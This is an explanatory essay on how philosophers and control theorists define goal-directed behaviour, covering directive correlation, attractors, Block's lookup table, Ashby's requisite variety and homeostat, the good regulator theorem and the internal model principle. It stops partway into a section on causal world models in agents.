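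In *Scientific Explanation*, R. B. Braithwaite (1953) defined goal-directed behaviour mainly by its plasticity. He used the term "variancy" for the collection of all the sets of outside conditions under which a system's behaviour would lead to a given outcome. The larger the variancy, the more plastic the behaviour. A falcon that can catch voles in long grass, short grass and snow has a larger variancy than one that can catch them only in short grass.

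Gerd Sommerhoff had given a more specific definition in *Analytical Biology* (1950). In a penalty kick, the striker's run-up influences both where the ball goes and which way the goalkeeper dives. If there are three places for the ball and three possible dives, only three of the nine combinations produce a save. In Sommerhoff's terms, the dive is "directively correlated" with the shot if a different run-up would have changed both, and the new dive would also have matched the new shot. A goalkeeper who always dives left will save some shots, but the dive isn't directively correlated with the shot, because a different run-up wouldn't have changed the dive.

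In *The Structure of Science*, Nagel (1961) called a system directively organised with respect to some state if a change in one part would by itself end that state, but changes in other parts compensate. His standard example is the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If someone drinks a litre of water, the kidneys excrete more water.

### Marbles, pendulums and a gas that shrinks

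Plasticity and persistence are together too broad a definition of goal-directed behaviour, because a marble in a bowl has both, and hardly anyone thinks that the bottom of the bowl is its goal. The marble is plastic because it comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, and persistent because it rolls back after a push. A pendulum with some friction behaves in the same way. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* uses the pendulum to introduce attractors. An attractor is a region of possible states that a system can enter but not leave, and that contains no smaller such region. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of states from which the system ends up in that attractor.

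Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring the controlling variables to be independent of each other, a condition that he took from Sommerhoff and that Okasha finds somewhat obscure. A formula makes it clearer. If a marble of mass *m* sits at an angle θ up the side of a round bowl, and *g* is the strength of gravity, then the force along the surface is

F = −*mg* sin θ.

The marble's displacement θ determines the restoring force on it. In the body, by contrast, any amount of water in the blood could in principle occur with any rate of excretion, so something has to coordinate the two.

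In a healthy body, the water content does determine the rate of excretion, so Nagel's condition makes sense only as a claim about what would happen if the controlling mechanism were disabled. A doctor can block the hormone that acts on the kidneys, and excretion will stop matching intake. But nobody can disconnect the marble's displacement from its restoring force while leaving the marble in the bowl. On this reading, the condition excludes marbles and pendulums but admits thermostats and the float valve in a toilet cistern. Anyone who sides with Bennett will still find that too generous.

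Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, accepts a similarly broad definition: an observer can ascribe a goal wherever many starting states lead to few final ones. A car that makes one trip across town doesn't qualify, because nobody has yet seen it start from somewhere else or in different traffic. A gas can qualify, however. Samengo imagines two chambers joined by a small door, and a demon that opens the door only to molecules coming from the right. However the molecules start out, they all end up on the left, so an observer can ascribe to the gas the goal of shrinking. If the observer counts the demon as part of the system, the pattern disappears, because the demon's memory still records where each molecule began.

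Samengo adds that if the demon takes weekends off, the description of the gas as wanting to shrink becomes less accurate. The demon's absence changes the gas's environment, and the gas has no other way of getting to the left, so its apparent goal depended entirely on something outside it.

### Goals that are missing, mixed or out of reach

A man who searches his flat for keys that are at the bottom of a canal is behaving in a goal-directed way, even though no signal from the keys guides him and nothing he does in the flat can lead him to them. The philosopher Israel Scheffler called this the difficulty of the missing goal-object. The difficulty is worse when the object doesn't exist, as in a search for the philosopher's stone.

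A man who searches his flat for keys that are not there still has a goal. Some philosophers have defined goals by internal representations, because the man has his keys in mind. This definition works well for people, but Nagel also counted a tadpole's development into a frog as goal-directed, and he could find nothing in the tadpole's genetic material that resembles a desire. Another approach is to say that the man would have found the keys if they had been in the flat. On this view, his goal depends on how he would behave across many environments, including ones where the keys are present.

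Scheffler also described a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it, which suggests that it was after a mouse. But if a bowl of cream had appeared, the cat would have gone for that, which by the same reasoning suggests that it was after cream. Tugby takes this to show that definitions based on counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened) may ascribe too many goals.

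An experimenter can sometimes tell which of two goals a system has by changing the environment so that the goals no longer coincide. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's (1973) example of plankton that change their depth during the day. Wright held that this keeps both their light and their oxygen supply steady, and that experiments with artificial light show that steady light is the goal and steady oxygen only a benefit. Okasha thinks the real benefit is probably avoiding predators, but agrees that the plankton respond mainly to light. The cat is a harder case, since an experiment would show it pursuing both mice and cream. That is good evidence that it wants food, but it doesn't show whether the cat was waiting for a mouse in particular this afternoon.

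Counterfactual definitions also fail when circumstances prevent a competent agent from reaching its goal. Tugby imagines a cat waiting for a mouse, whose owner would offer the cat salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, so the cat would never catch it. Stipulating that the cat's relevant properties stay the same until the hunt is over solves this case, because the salmon changes what the cat wants. It does not solve the case of a bird of prey that keeps the same aim but misses because its prey casts confusing shadows. Adding "unless there is an obstacle" hardly helps, because nobody could list every obstacle, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents success, the condition is trivially true.

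Tugby mentions a more promising idea, which David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed for dispositions such as fragility. It requires the result in a suitable proportion of cases rather than in every case. Suppose researchers release a mouse in 100 different rooms and the cat catches it in 90, but fails in five rooms that contain salmon and five where a door is locked. Those ten failures would not count against the cat's having the goal. Applied to goals, the proposal makes generalisation part of the definition, though somebody still has to choose the rooms and the proportion.

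Testing a system in more environments doesn't help with failures that occur in all of them. Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that systematically wounds its prey and seldom kills it. More tests would seem to confirm that the bird aims to wound. We would need a separate check on its competence, such as whether a bird with stronger talons would go on to kill.

Tugby responds by abandoning the attempt to reduce goals to counterfactuals. He suggests that goal-directedness may be a real power of certain complex systems, directed at an outcome whether or not it occurs, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. A system can then keep its goal however often it fails. But this gives an observer no new way to identify the goal, and Tugby concedes that it may not cover impossible goals, such as finding the largest prime number.

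### Right answers from a table

All these definitions could also be too broad in another way, because a system might do the right thing everywhere without anything inside it that resembles pursuing a goal. The best-known example is from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which is about intelligence. Block imagined programmers who write out all the sensible typed conversations up to a certain length and store them in a machine. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine converses as sensibly as a human, but Block held that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, since the programmers did all the thinking.

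The noughts-and-crosses table in Shah's example fails as soon as the rule changes. Block's machine would not fail this way, because its programmers have already listed every situation an examiner could present. An equivalent machine for goals would store the right move for every position in every maze, so it would generalise perfectly over those mazes without planning.

Critics usually object that the table could not exist. If a person could continue a conversation in ten sensible ways at each of 100 turns, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ branches, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answered that even an impossible machine can be a counterexample to a definition of intelligence, and he is right. But the size of the table does matter to someone who has watched a real system succeed and wants to know what that system probably contains.

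How much the lookup-table counterexample matters depends on how many environments the test can draw from. A maze with 100 squares and 20 doors, each open or shut, has 2²⁰ versions, about a million. A table with one move for each square in each version needs about 100 million entries, which would fit on a memory stick. With 300 doors there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ versions, and no table could cover them all. A system that copes with a random sample of these must therefore be using something more compact than a table.

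Something more economical need not be a represented goal, however. Seth, in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, recalls Konrad Lorenz's observations of mother ducks. Lorenz grouped the many things a mother duck does for her ducklings as parenting. He later found that quite different stimuli trigger these behaviours, and that all they have in common is the duckling as a human observer sees it. Seth also cites Herbert Simon's imaginary ant, which follows one simple rule for avoiding clumps of sand but traces a very complicated path because the beach is complex.

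### A utility function for anything

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) raised a more basic problem. Economists and AI researchers often describe an agent as maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. If an outcome can be a whole history of the world, any behaviour fits this description.

Suppose a device moves left (L) or right (R) at each of three steps, giving 2³ = 8 possible histories, and it actually goes L, R, R. Let U be 1 for the history LRR and 0 for the other seven. Each of its moves maximises U. If it had gone R, R, L, an observer could have assigned the 1 to that history instead. The same construction works for a marble, or for Dennett's lectern, which maximises a function that is 1 for staying put at all three steps. Saying that a system maximises some utility function therefore rules out no behaviour,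 so it can't be used to predict what the device will do at a fourth step.

One remedy is to require a simple goal. Picking out one history from eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as recording the three moves. After 1,000 steps, the record and the function each need 1,000 bits, so the function has compressed nothing. The goal "end up beside the charger" stays the same length however long the device runs. But simplicity is not enough, because a jammed device that always moves left fits the very simple goal of moving left. *Goal-directedness*, a post on explanations of behaviour, suggests counting behaviour as goal-directed only if goals explain it better than rival explanations do. This would exclude the jammed device, because "it is stuck" explains its behaviour at least as well.

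Another remedy is to hold the goal fixed while the environment changes. Suppose someone moves the charger and the device now goes RRL instead of LRR. The function that rewarded LRR still predicts LRR, which is now wrong, while the goal of reaching the charger predicts both paths.

A sceptic can get round this too, by defining a single function that gives 1 to whatever the device's own policy would do in each environment and 0 to everything else. The function never changes, and the device always maximises it. To block this move, a definition has to restrict what a goal may mention, for instance to results in the world rather than the device's policy, or require the goal to be much shorter to state than the policy. Neither a fixed goal nor a simple one is enough alone, but requiring both excludes the jammed device and the sceptic's function, provided that people can agree on a language in which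 to measure simplicity.

### Attractors and optimising systems

Recent writers have mostly returned to persistence and plasticity and tried to explain what produces them. Daniel McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, argued that a goal-directed thing always moves inside a larger structure that directs it in a general way without determining every movement. For example, a bacterium swimming towards food is inside a chemical gradient that redirects it wherever it strays. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, defend the account as consistent with physical determinism. The account explains persistence well, but it makes the system's success depend on the larger structure. If someone stirs the water until the food is evenly spread, the bacterium no longer has a gradient to direct it.

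Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, identifies a goal with an attractor that is far from equilibrium, meaning roughly that the system needs a continuing flow of energy to stay there. This excludes a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which stays there without one.

Defining goal-directedness as returning to an attractor doesn't exclude a candle flame, which burns fuel continuously and recovers its shape after a draught. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that returning to an attractor is not sufficient, because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. In their view, these systems differ in where the standard of success comes from. A user sets it for a thermostat, whereas a cell has to keep rebuilding the parts its own existence depends on. They therefore define goal-directedness as maintenance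 biased towards viability, and reserve "agency" for systems that also anticipate possible futures and adjust how they interact with the environment accordingly. By this definition, a torpedo has no goal of its own, because it destroys itself when it succeeds. A parent who dies saving a child is a more serious difficulty for the definition, since the goal is plainly the parent's.

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, make the opposite complaint, that Heylighen's energy condition excludes too much. They study Lenia, a simulation in which each cell of a grid brightens or fades according to a weighted average of the cells around it. Some patterns, which researchers call creatures, keep their shape as they move across the grid. Lenia has no explicit energy, so on Heylighen's account no Lenia creature could have a goal.

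Cool and colleagues hid regions of the grid so that nearby cells received no information from them. They placed four creatures in ten such environments, started each one in 360 different directions and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps. The hidden regions could destroy the creatures. Three of the four tended to turn away, although nobody had designed or evolved them to do so, and the fourth died when it met a hidden region.

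To find out why, the researchers hid a three-by-three-cell patch at every point of each creature's body in turn. Hiding a patch on one flank generally turned the creature toward the other side. Large turns happened only during long recoveries, when the creature's shape became badly distorted and close to the edge of its basin of attraction. The attractor fixes the creature's shape but not its heading, so the creature can recover its shape while facing another way. The new heading happens to lead away from the hidden region, and the researchers acknowledge that this "could have been otherwise".

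The three creatures are persistent and plastic in keeping their shape in environments that nobody prepared them for. But most of their avoidance comes from one link between a disturbance on one side and a turn towards the other, so they would do poorly on Bennett's unity condition. The fourth creature also has an attractor of the same kind and a free heading. If keeping its shape is a goal, the creature has that goal but lacks the competence to achieve it here. Cool and colleagues suggest that a measure based on the geometry of attractors might put marbles, Lenia creatures and more familiar agents on one spectrum, but leave open whether such a measure is possible.

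Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a large set of configurations, the basin, into a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so despite perturbations along the way. This definition also includes the marble in a bowl. A satellite in orbit does not qualify, because a nudge leaves it in a different orbit. Flint doesn't separate an agent from its environment, so when a person builds a house, the optimising system includes the builder, the timber and the site. He then distinguishes systems by how many kinds of perturbation they withstand, whether the part that does the optimising is separate from the part that changes, and whether a small alteration would give the system a new target. The marble does badly on all three. For example, giving it a new target would require reshaping the bowl, while a builder would need only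 a new drawing.

### A wide basin and a changed environment

A wide basin of attraction and an ability to adjust are different properties. Let *x* be the state of the system and *e* the state of its environment. A basin is wide if many values of *x* lead to the goal while *e* stays the same. A system adjusts if it still reaches the goal after *e* has changed in a way that would have made its earlier behaviour fail.

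The marble has a wide basin of attraction, but how well it adjusts to change depends on how one describes its goal. If someone tilts the bowl, the marble rolls to the new lowest point, which is a success if its goal was the lowest point but a failure if its goal was a particular spot on the glass. The marble fails more clearly when it meets a small ridge. It stops there, like James's iron filings against the card, because it would have to move up before it could move down.

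Of the definitions so far, Sommerhoff's best distinguishes new starting points from new environments. Directive correlation requires the circumstances to vary and the response to vary with them, so a goalkeeper who can stop only one kind of shot, though from any starting position, does not meet the definition for other kinds of shot. Shah's criterion also makes the distinction, because it concerns what a system will do in new circumstances. Nagel's independence condition shows that something must link the disturbance to the compensation, but it applies equally to disturbances inside and outside the system. Braithwaite's variancy is a list of conditions that one could sort by hand into new starting points and new environments, but the size of the list does not show how many of each it contains.

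The attractor accounts tend to blur the distinction. If the state includes the environment, as it does in Flint's account, then a moved obstacle is just another point in the basin, and a system could have a very large basin made up almost entirely of different starting positions. Cool and colleagues' concept of the set of states from which a creature recovers after one type of perturbation would help, because it lets an observer examine each kind of change separately. McShea's directing structures and the viability condition of López-Díaz and Gershenson concern where the direction or the standard comes from, not how much change a system can absorb.

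Negative feedback corrects for some changes but not others. When a homing torpedo's target moves, the error changes and the rudder turns in response. But if a mechanic reverses the rudder cables, the torpedo fails in the same way as Dennett's thermostat with its wiring reversed. With *k* now at −0.5, the error grows from 8 degrees to 12 and then 18.

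## Proofs about regulators: what holding a quantity steady requires

Feedback alone does not guarantee that a device reaches its target. Control theory, the mathematics of such devices, has produced several proofs about what a regulator needs to hold a quantity near a target despite disturbances. The goal is usually modest, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees. Psychologists and roboticists have nevertheless cited two of these results as proof that any successful agent must contain a model of its world. Thobani documents this habit in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* and thinks it is mistaken.

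### Enough responses

The simplest result concerns only how many different things a regulator can do. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) calls it the law of requisite variety. Suppose a heater can add 0, 10 or 20 degrees to the outside temperature, and the target is 20 degrees. Each entry below is the resulting room temperature.

| Outside | Heater off | Heater low | Heater high |
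|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |

No column contains the same temperature twice, because a single heater setting turns different weather into different room temperatures. To get the same result in every row, the regulator must use a new column each time, and with three columns it runs out after three rows. When it is −10 outside, the room can't reach 20. In general, if there are *r* disturbances and *c* responses, and no column repeats an outcome, there will be at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. Here that is 4/3, which means at least two. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law becomes

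V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

The law is a fact about how entries can be arranged in a rectangular table. Ashby stresses that it does not depend on experiment, so no new circuit or material could overturn it.

A regulator has less to do if its surroundings absorb part of the disturbance. Thick walls, for example, may make a frosty night and a mild one feel the same indoors. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on Principia Cybernetica Web, calls this buffering and subtracts a further constant for it. A regulator also needs fewer responses if several outcomes are acceptable. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry, which is enough because sherry suits Mr A and Mr C, and gin suits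 Mrs B. The butler still has to know which guest has come before he chooses the drink.

This gives some support to Dennett's idea that a device needs more senses and more abilities to cope with more environments. When different disturbances call for different responses, the regulator needs both those responses and some information about which disturbance has occurred. But the law sets only a minimum, so a regulator can meet it and still fail. A heater that could add 0, 1 or 2 degrees would also have three responses, and it would be too weak to keep a room warm in January.

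### The good regulator theorem

Ashby later argued that a regulator must also resemble what it regulates. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, write S for the events in the system, R for the regulator's own events, and Z for the outcome that the two produce together. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy is a measure of spread,

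H(Z) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. It is zero if the outcome never varies. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator acts as a function of the system's state. In other words, there is a mapping *h* such that whenever the system is in state *s*, the regulator does *h*(*s*).

To prove this, suppose that in one state of the system a regulator's responses sometimes lead to 20 degrees and sometimes to 21. If those are the only outcomes and each occurs half the time, the entropy is 1 bit. If the regulator produces one of them three times in four, the entropy falls to 0.81 bits, and if it always produces the same one, the entropy is zero. The original regulator was therefore not optimal. So all the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Deleting all but one of them leaves the entropy unchanged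 and makes the regulator a function from states to responses.

This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The mathematician John Baez got stuck on the paper, complaining that it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and never clearly states its hypotheses and conclusion, so he worked out his own guess at the theorem. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex.

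Even the simplest optimal regulator need not contain anything people would ordinarily call a model. Thobani imagines a golfer on a green sloped so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The simplest way to putt is at one fixed angle, say 63 degrees. A fixed angle is a constant function of the hole's position, so under the theorem the golfer counts as a model of that position, even though the angle contains no information about where the hole is.

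A regulator can also achieve low entropy without succeeding. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes one that can't always keep the streets clean but can reliably leave them full of rubbish by doing nothing, which would give the lower entropy. Wentworth replies that one can choose the outcome variable so that lower entropy means better results. That is true, but someone then has to decide what counts as success, as with Dennett's thermostat.

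Wentworth's more serious objection is that the proof assumes the regulator can observe the system's state directly. If it can, it might copy that state to its output, which hardly counts as modelling. If it has to infer the state from other data, an optimal regulator without unnecessary randomness will behave like one that first works out the state and then responds. But it need not work out the state internally to behave this way, just as the table in Shah's noughts-and-crosses example need not search for its moves.

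Wentworth repairs the theorem by making the regulator store information before the task is revealed. Suppose a caretaker reads all the instruments in a building each evening and leaves a note for the morning shift. If the morning shift only ever has to decide whether to light the boiler, the note need only say "yes" or "no". But the shift may also have to decide about frozen pipes, fuel orders or a jammed window. If the possible tasks are so varied that any two different estimates of the building's state would require different actions in at least one of them, then the shortest note that still allows the best action every time must be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the building's states, given the readings. The stored information then deserves to be called a model, and the variety of tasks makes it necessary. Later theorems about agents with many goals rely on the same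 idea.

### A heated room and the internal model principle

Wentworth's caretaker has many tasks, whereas a heating controller has one. Let T be the room's temperature and T_out the temperature outside. The room loses heat in proportion to the difference between them, and the heater supplies an amount *u*, which we can measure by how many degrees an hour it would add to the room:

dT/d*t* = −*a*(T − T_out) + *u*, with *a* = 0.1.

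A proportional controller heats in proportion to the error, *u* = K(20 − T), and here K = 0.9. The temperature settles when the heater replaces exactly what the room loses, which gives

error = 20 − T = *a*(20 − T_out) / (*a* + K).

If it is 0 degrees outside, the error is 0.1 × 20 / 1 = 2, and the room settles at 18. At −10 outside, the error is 3 and the room settles at 17. The controller heats only when there is an error, so it can offset a constant heat loss only if some error remains. Raising K to 9.9 reduces the error to 0.2 degrees in the first case, but no finite K removes it.

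Engineers remove it by adding an integral term, which accumulates past errors:

*u* = 0.9 × error + 0.2 × (running total of the error).

The running total keeps changing until the error is zero, so the room can settle only at 20. At that point the second term supplies 2 degrees an hour when it is 0 outside and 3 when it is −10. This works for any constant outside temperature the heater is powerful enough to offset.

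The integral term can't hold the room at 20 degrees if the outside temperature keeps changing. If the outside temperature falls by 1 degree an hour, the heater has to supply 0.1 more each hour. The integral term grows each hour by 0.2 times the error, so the room stays 0.5 degrees too cold for as long as the fall continues. If the outside temperature swings by 5 degrees either side of its average every 24 hours, the room swings by about 0.45 degrees either side of 20.

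An engineer can remove both errors by building the pattern of the weather into the controller. A second integrator, which adds up the first one's running total, can keep the heat rising steadily even when the error is zero. For the daily swing, the controller needs a part that oscillates by itself once every 24 hours, since a 23-hour period would not work. The error then adjusts only the size and timing of the oscillation.

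This is an instance of the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham developed in the 1970s. The explanatory post *The Internal Model Principle* gives the usual slogan that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment, but adds that "every word needs a footnote". *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) makes two more precise claims. The first is that a controller that relies on error feedback and regulates perfectly contains an internal model. The second is that a controller that still regulates perfectly when the details of the system change slightly must have both error feedback and an internal model.

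"Error feedback" here means that the outside world influences the controller only through the error. Once the error is zero, the controller's next state depends on its present state alone. Yet the heat must keep changing if the weather does, so the controller has to generate the changes by itself. Wonham proves this for systems with finitely many states that change in steps. Let α_E take the outside world from one state *e* to the next, let γ(*e*) be the controller's state when the outside world is in *e*, and let α_C be the controller's own rule for moving to its next state. Then

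α_C(γ(*e*)) = γ(α_E(*e*)),

and γ never assigns one controller state to two different outside states. The controller therefore steps through a faithful copy of the outside pattern. The proof also assumes that the whole system settles down into behaviour that the outside world determines, and that the controller's states over time reveal which state the outside world is in.

"Model" has a narrow meaning in this result. The integral controller embodies one assumption, that the outside temperature is constant, and no estimate of how fast the house loses heat. A controller with a thermometer outside could instead use the value *a* = 0.1 to compute that a room at 20 degrees needs 2 units of heat when it is 0 outside. Conant and Ashby regarded responding to the cause of a disturbance as the more advanced method, because it can prevent an error from ever occurring. They describe a cow with a sensitive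 thermometer in its brain. When icy air hits the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in its skin have already detected the cold.

But suppose someone opens a window and *a* doubles to 0.2. The controller that computes the heat still supplies 2 units, and the room sinks to 10 degrees. With the integral controller, the room cools for a while and then returns to 20, by which time the integral term supplies 4 units. That term would also be 4 if the window were shut and it were −20 outside. The controller cannot distinguish these situations, and does not need to in order to hold the room at 20. So a regulator can cope with a change in its environment without a world model.

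According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025), the classical version of the principle covers only linear systems, and nonlinear systems need extra assumptions before anything like it holds. Wonham says that his own version represents only a primitive "intelligence" and leaves questions about learning and adaptation open.

Thobani argues that the principle's test for a model is still too easy to pass. As a bicycle rides over bumps, the length of its suspension spring mirrors the height of the ground, and Thobani shows that one can describe the bicycle so that it meets all of Wonham's conditions. But the spring mirrors the ground only because the ground pushes it. Requiring the controller to run without such pushes does not solve the problem. Thobani imagines a rock that the first wave throws either up the beach or onto the seabed, and whose radioactive decay acts as a clock. If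 the waves alternate regularly, the rock's position and clock are enough to work out the height of every later wave, so some grouping of the rock's states will match the waves. He proposes that a genuine model must make predictions that the system uses.

The heating controller with the 24-hour oscillator comes much closer to meeting that demand than the spring or the rock, because it uses the oscillator as a very small model of the daily weather pattern. If someone disconnects its thermometer once the error is zero, it will go on supplying the right heat through the next night, as long as the weather keeps to that pattern.

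### The homeostat

None of these controllers could handle the reversed wiring that made Dennett's thermostat fail, and an integral term would make the problem worse. Ashby built a machine that could handle this kind of change and described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952).

The machine, which he called the homeostat, had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit produced a current proportional to how far its magnet had turned from the centre. This current went to the other three units, where it passed through a coil and turned their magnets. Each coil had one control for the direction of the incoming current and another for how much of it got through. With some settings, all four magnets returned to the centre after a push, but with others each movement amplified the next and the magnets swung away faster and faster.

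Ashby then connected the units through stepping switches. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, so together they offered 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. He took the electrical values for the positions from a published table of random numbers. If a magnet turned about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and its switch began moving from position to position. The switch stopped only when the magnet came back.

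In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the connection by hand. The magnet moved away from its central position, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth brought the magnet back. In a test with three units, he reversed the effect of the second magnet on the third. After some switching, the machine settled with the effect of the first magnet on the second also reversed, which cancelled out his change. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing until after he built the machine. The machine reached a setting that was stable with the fibre in place but became unstable when he removed it.

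Ashby compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot. If the ailerons are connected in reverse, an ordinary automatic pilot fails in the same way as the torpedo with reversed rudder cables, and the aeroplane crashes. A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll became large enough, it would start trying other connections.

The homeostat therefore meets half of Dennett's two-way constraint, because a change in its environment pushes it into a new state that suits the new conditions. It does this with very poor perception. Each unit detects only the currents it receives and whether its own magnet has gone too far. Nothing in the machine represents the reversed wire or the glass fibre, and it has no model from which to work out a remedy. Only the limit that triggers the switches stays fixed throughout, and this is the nearest thing the machine has to a goal. A system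 can thus adjust to a new environment without rich senses or a prior model, at least when it is small and can survive a few failures first, which an aeroplane near the ground could not.

Time is the other cost. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit has an even chance of landing on a suitable setting, and that the machine becomes stable only when every unit has one at the same moment. With *n* units, the expected number of trials is then

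2ⁿ.

Four units need about 16 trials. At one trial a second, 20 units need about 12 days and 100 units need 4 × 10²² years. If each unit could find its setting separately and keep it, 100 units would need only about 200 trials. But in a densely connected machine, a change in one unit can upset all the others.

Because the system does this searching itself, its designer has less to specify. *Design for a Brain* estimates that an ordinary stable system with 1,000 variables needs at least 1,000 correct adjustments, whereas the designer of a system of the homeostat's type has to specify only about six things. A model would shorten the search. For example, a pilot who understands that the ailerons are working backwards can reverse the controls at once.

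### What a successful regulator must share with its world

Two papers from 2025 defend the idea that successful regulators have models, and each does so by changing what "model" means. Ruffini uses shared information. Let K(*x*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a record *x*, such as a winter's readings from the thermometer in a room. With the heating on, the readings are nearly all 20 and a short program can produce them. With it off, they follow the weather and need a long one. Let Δ be the difference between the two lengths. The information that a world W and a regulator R share is

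M(W : R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

the number of bits one saves by describing the two together instead of separately. Ruffini starts by assuming that shorter programs are more probable, and proves that after someone has observed the regulated record *x*,

P(W, R | *x*) ≤ C × 2^(M(W : R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. Each bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ roughly halves the limit on how probable that pair can be. If Δ is 1,000 and a pair shares 990 bits, for instance, the limit is 1,024 times lower than it would be if they shared the full 1,000.

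A regulator can cancel the effects of 1,000 bits of weather without its program containing about 1,000 bits of information about the weather. A regulator can't share more information with the world than its own program contains, give or take a small correction, and an integral controller's program is a line of arithmetic. Yet that controller can hold the temperature steady through a whole winter of irregular weather, to within the precision of an ordinary thermometer, because it receives information about the weather through the error as the winter goes on. Ruffini's bound concerns which explanations of a record deserve more weight under the assumption that favours short programs. It doesn't guarantee that any particular working thermostat has much of a model.

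Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, ask instead when an observer can consistently describe a regulator as having beliefs. An observer first chooses a "good set" of situations, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The device counts as a good regulator if there is some non-empty collection of situations inside the good set that the device and its environment, once in it, never leave. A situation here is a pair (*x*, *y*) of a device state and an environment state. If R now stands for that collection, the observer can attribute to the device in state *x* the belief that the environment is in one of the states

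ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) is in R}.

Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change as a reasonable person's would, given what the device does and senses, except that the device may forget some of what it could have known. They also prove the converse, so a device is a good regulator in a given environment exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs about that environment to it that change in this way and always include the belief that its goal is met.

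A plain thermostat makes a small enough example to check by hand. Suppose the room gains a degree per step with the heater on and loses one with it off. The thermostat turns the heater off when it reads 23 or more and on when it reads 21 or less, and otherwise leaves it alone. Starting from 21 with the heater on, the room goes to 22, then to 23 (off), then to 22 and back to 21 (on). The heater is on at 21 or 22 and off at 23 or 22, so

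ψ(on) = {21, 22} and ψ(off) = {22, 23}.

A person who believes the room is at 21 or 22, with the heater on, would expect 22 or 23 next. If the thermometer then read 23, they would know the temperature exactly. The thermostat switches off at that point, and the belief that goes with "off" is 22 or 23, which is consistent with the evidence but vaguer than it allows. Another observer could start from a wider set of situations and interpret "on" as 19 to 24 and "off" as 20 to 25. The theorem does not favour either interpretation.

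The theorem covers every good regulator in a deterministic, discrete-time setting, and it is this general because it requires so little. Virgo and colleagues point out that even a doorstop qualifies. It has only one state, so the belief attributed to it about the door never changes, and they call its model trivial. A detective who rules out suspects one after another is at the other extreme. Virgo and colleagues say the difference lies in how closely changes in the regulator's state are tied to changes in its environment's state, but they leave open how to measure this. They also describe their approach as related to Dennett's intentional stance. The observer chooses the boundary of the device, its goal and the collection R, but the regularities that make the description work are real.

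A plain thermostat therefore has a model in the sense that an observer can consistently read its two states as two beliefs about the temperature, which puts it slightly above the doorstop. It does not have a model in the sense of the internal model principle, because nothing in it reproduces the pattern of the weather, and the room's temperature keeps swinging between 21 and 23 degrees. It also fails a literal version of Conant and Ashby's test, since the heater may be either on or off at 22 degrees. Only the observer's description includes the fact that the heater warms the room; the thermostat just has a wire that somebody connected correctly. If an electrician reverses that connection, the beliefs the observer attributed to the thermostat become false, and the thermostat cannot correct them.

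## Proofs about agents: what success across many environments and goals requires

Wentworth's caretaker had to pass on everything the instruments revealed about the building, because the morning shift might face any of a great many tasks. Since 2024, researchers have proved several similar results about agents. Each proof assumes that an agent succeeds across a large family of environments or goals, and derives what information about the world the agent must have. The conclusions are stronger than the good regulator theorem, which a golfer with one fixed putting angle could satisfy. They all take the agent's goals as given, so they concern what a system needs in order to generalise and leave open whether generalising shows that it has a goal.

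### One goal in many environments

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent with a single fixed goal. They describe its environment as a set of variables, some of which causally influence others. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment then changes through interventions.

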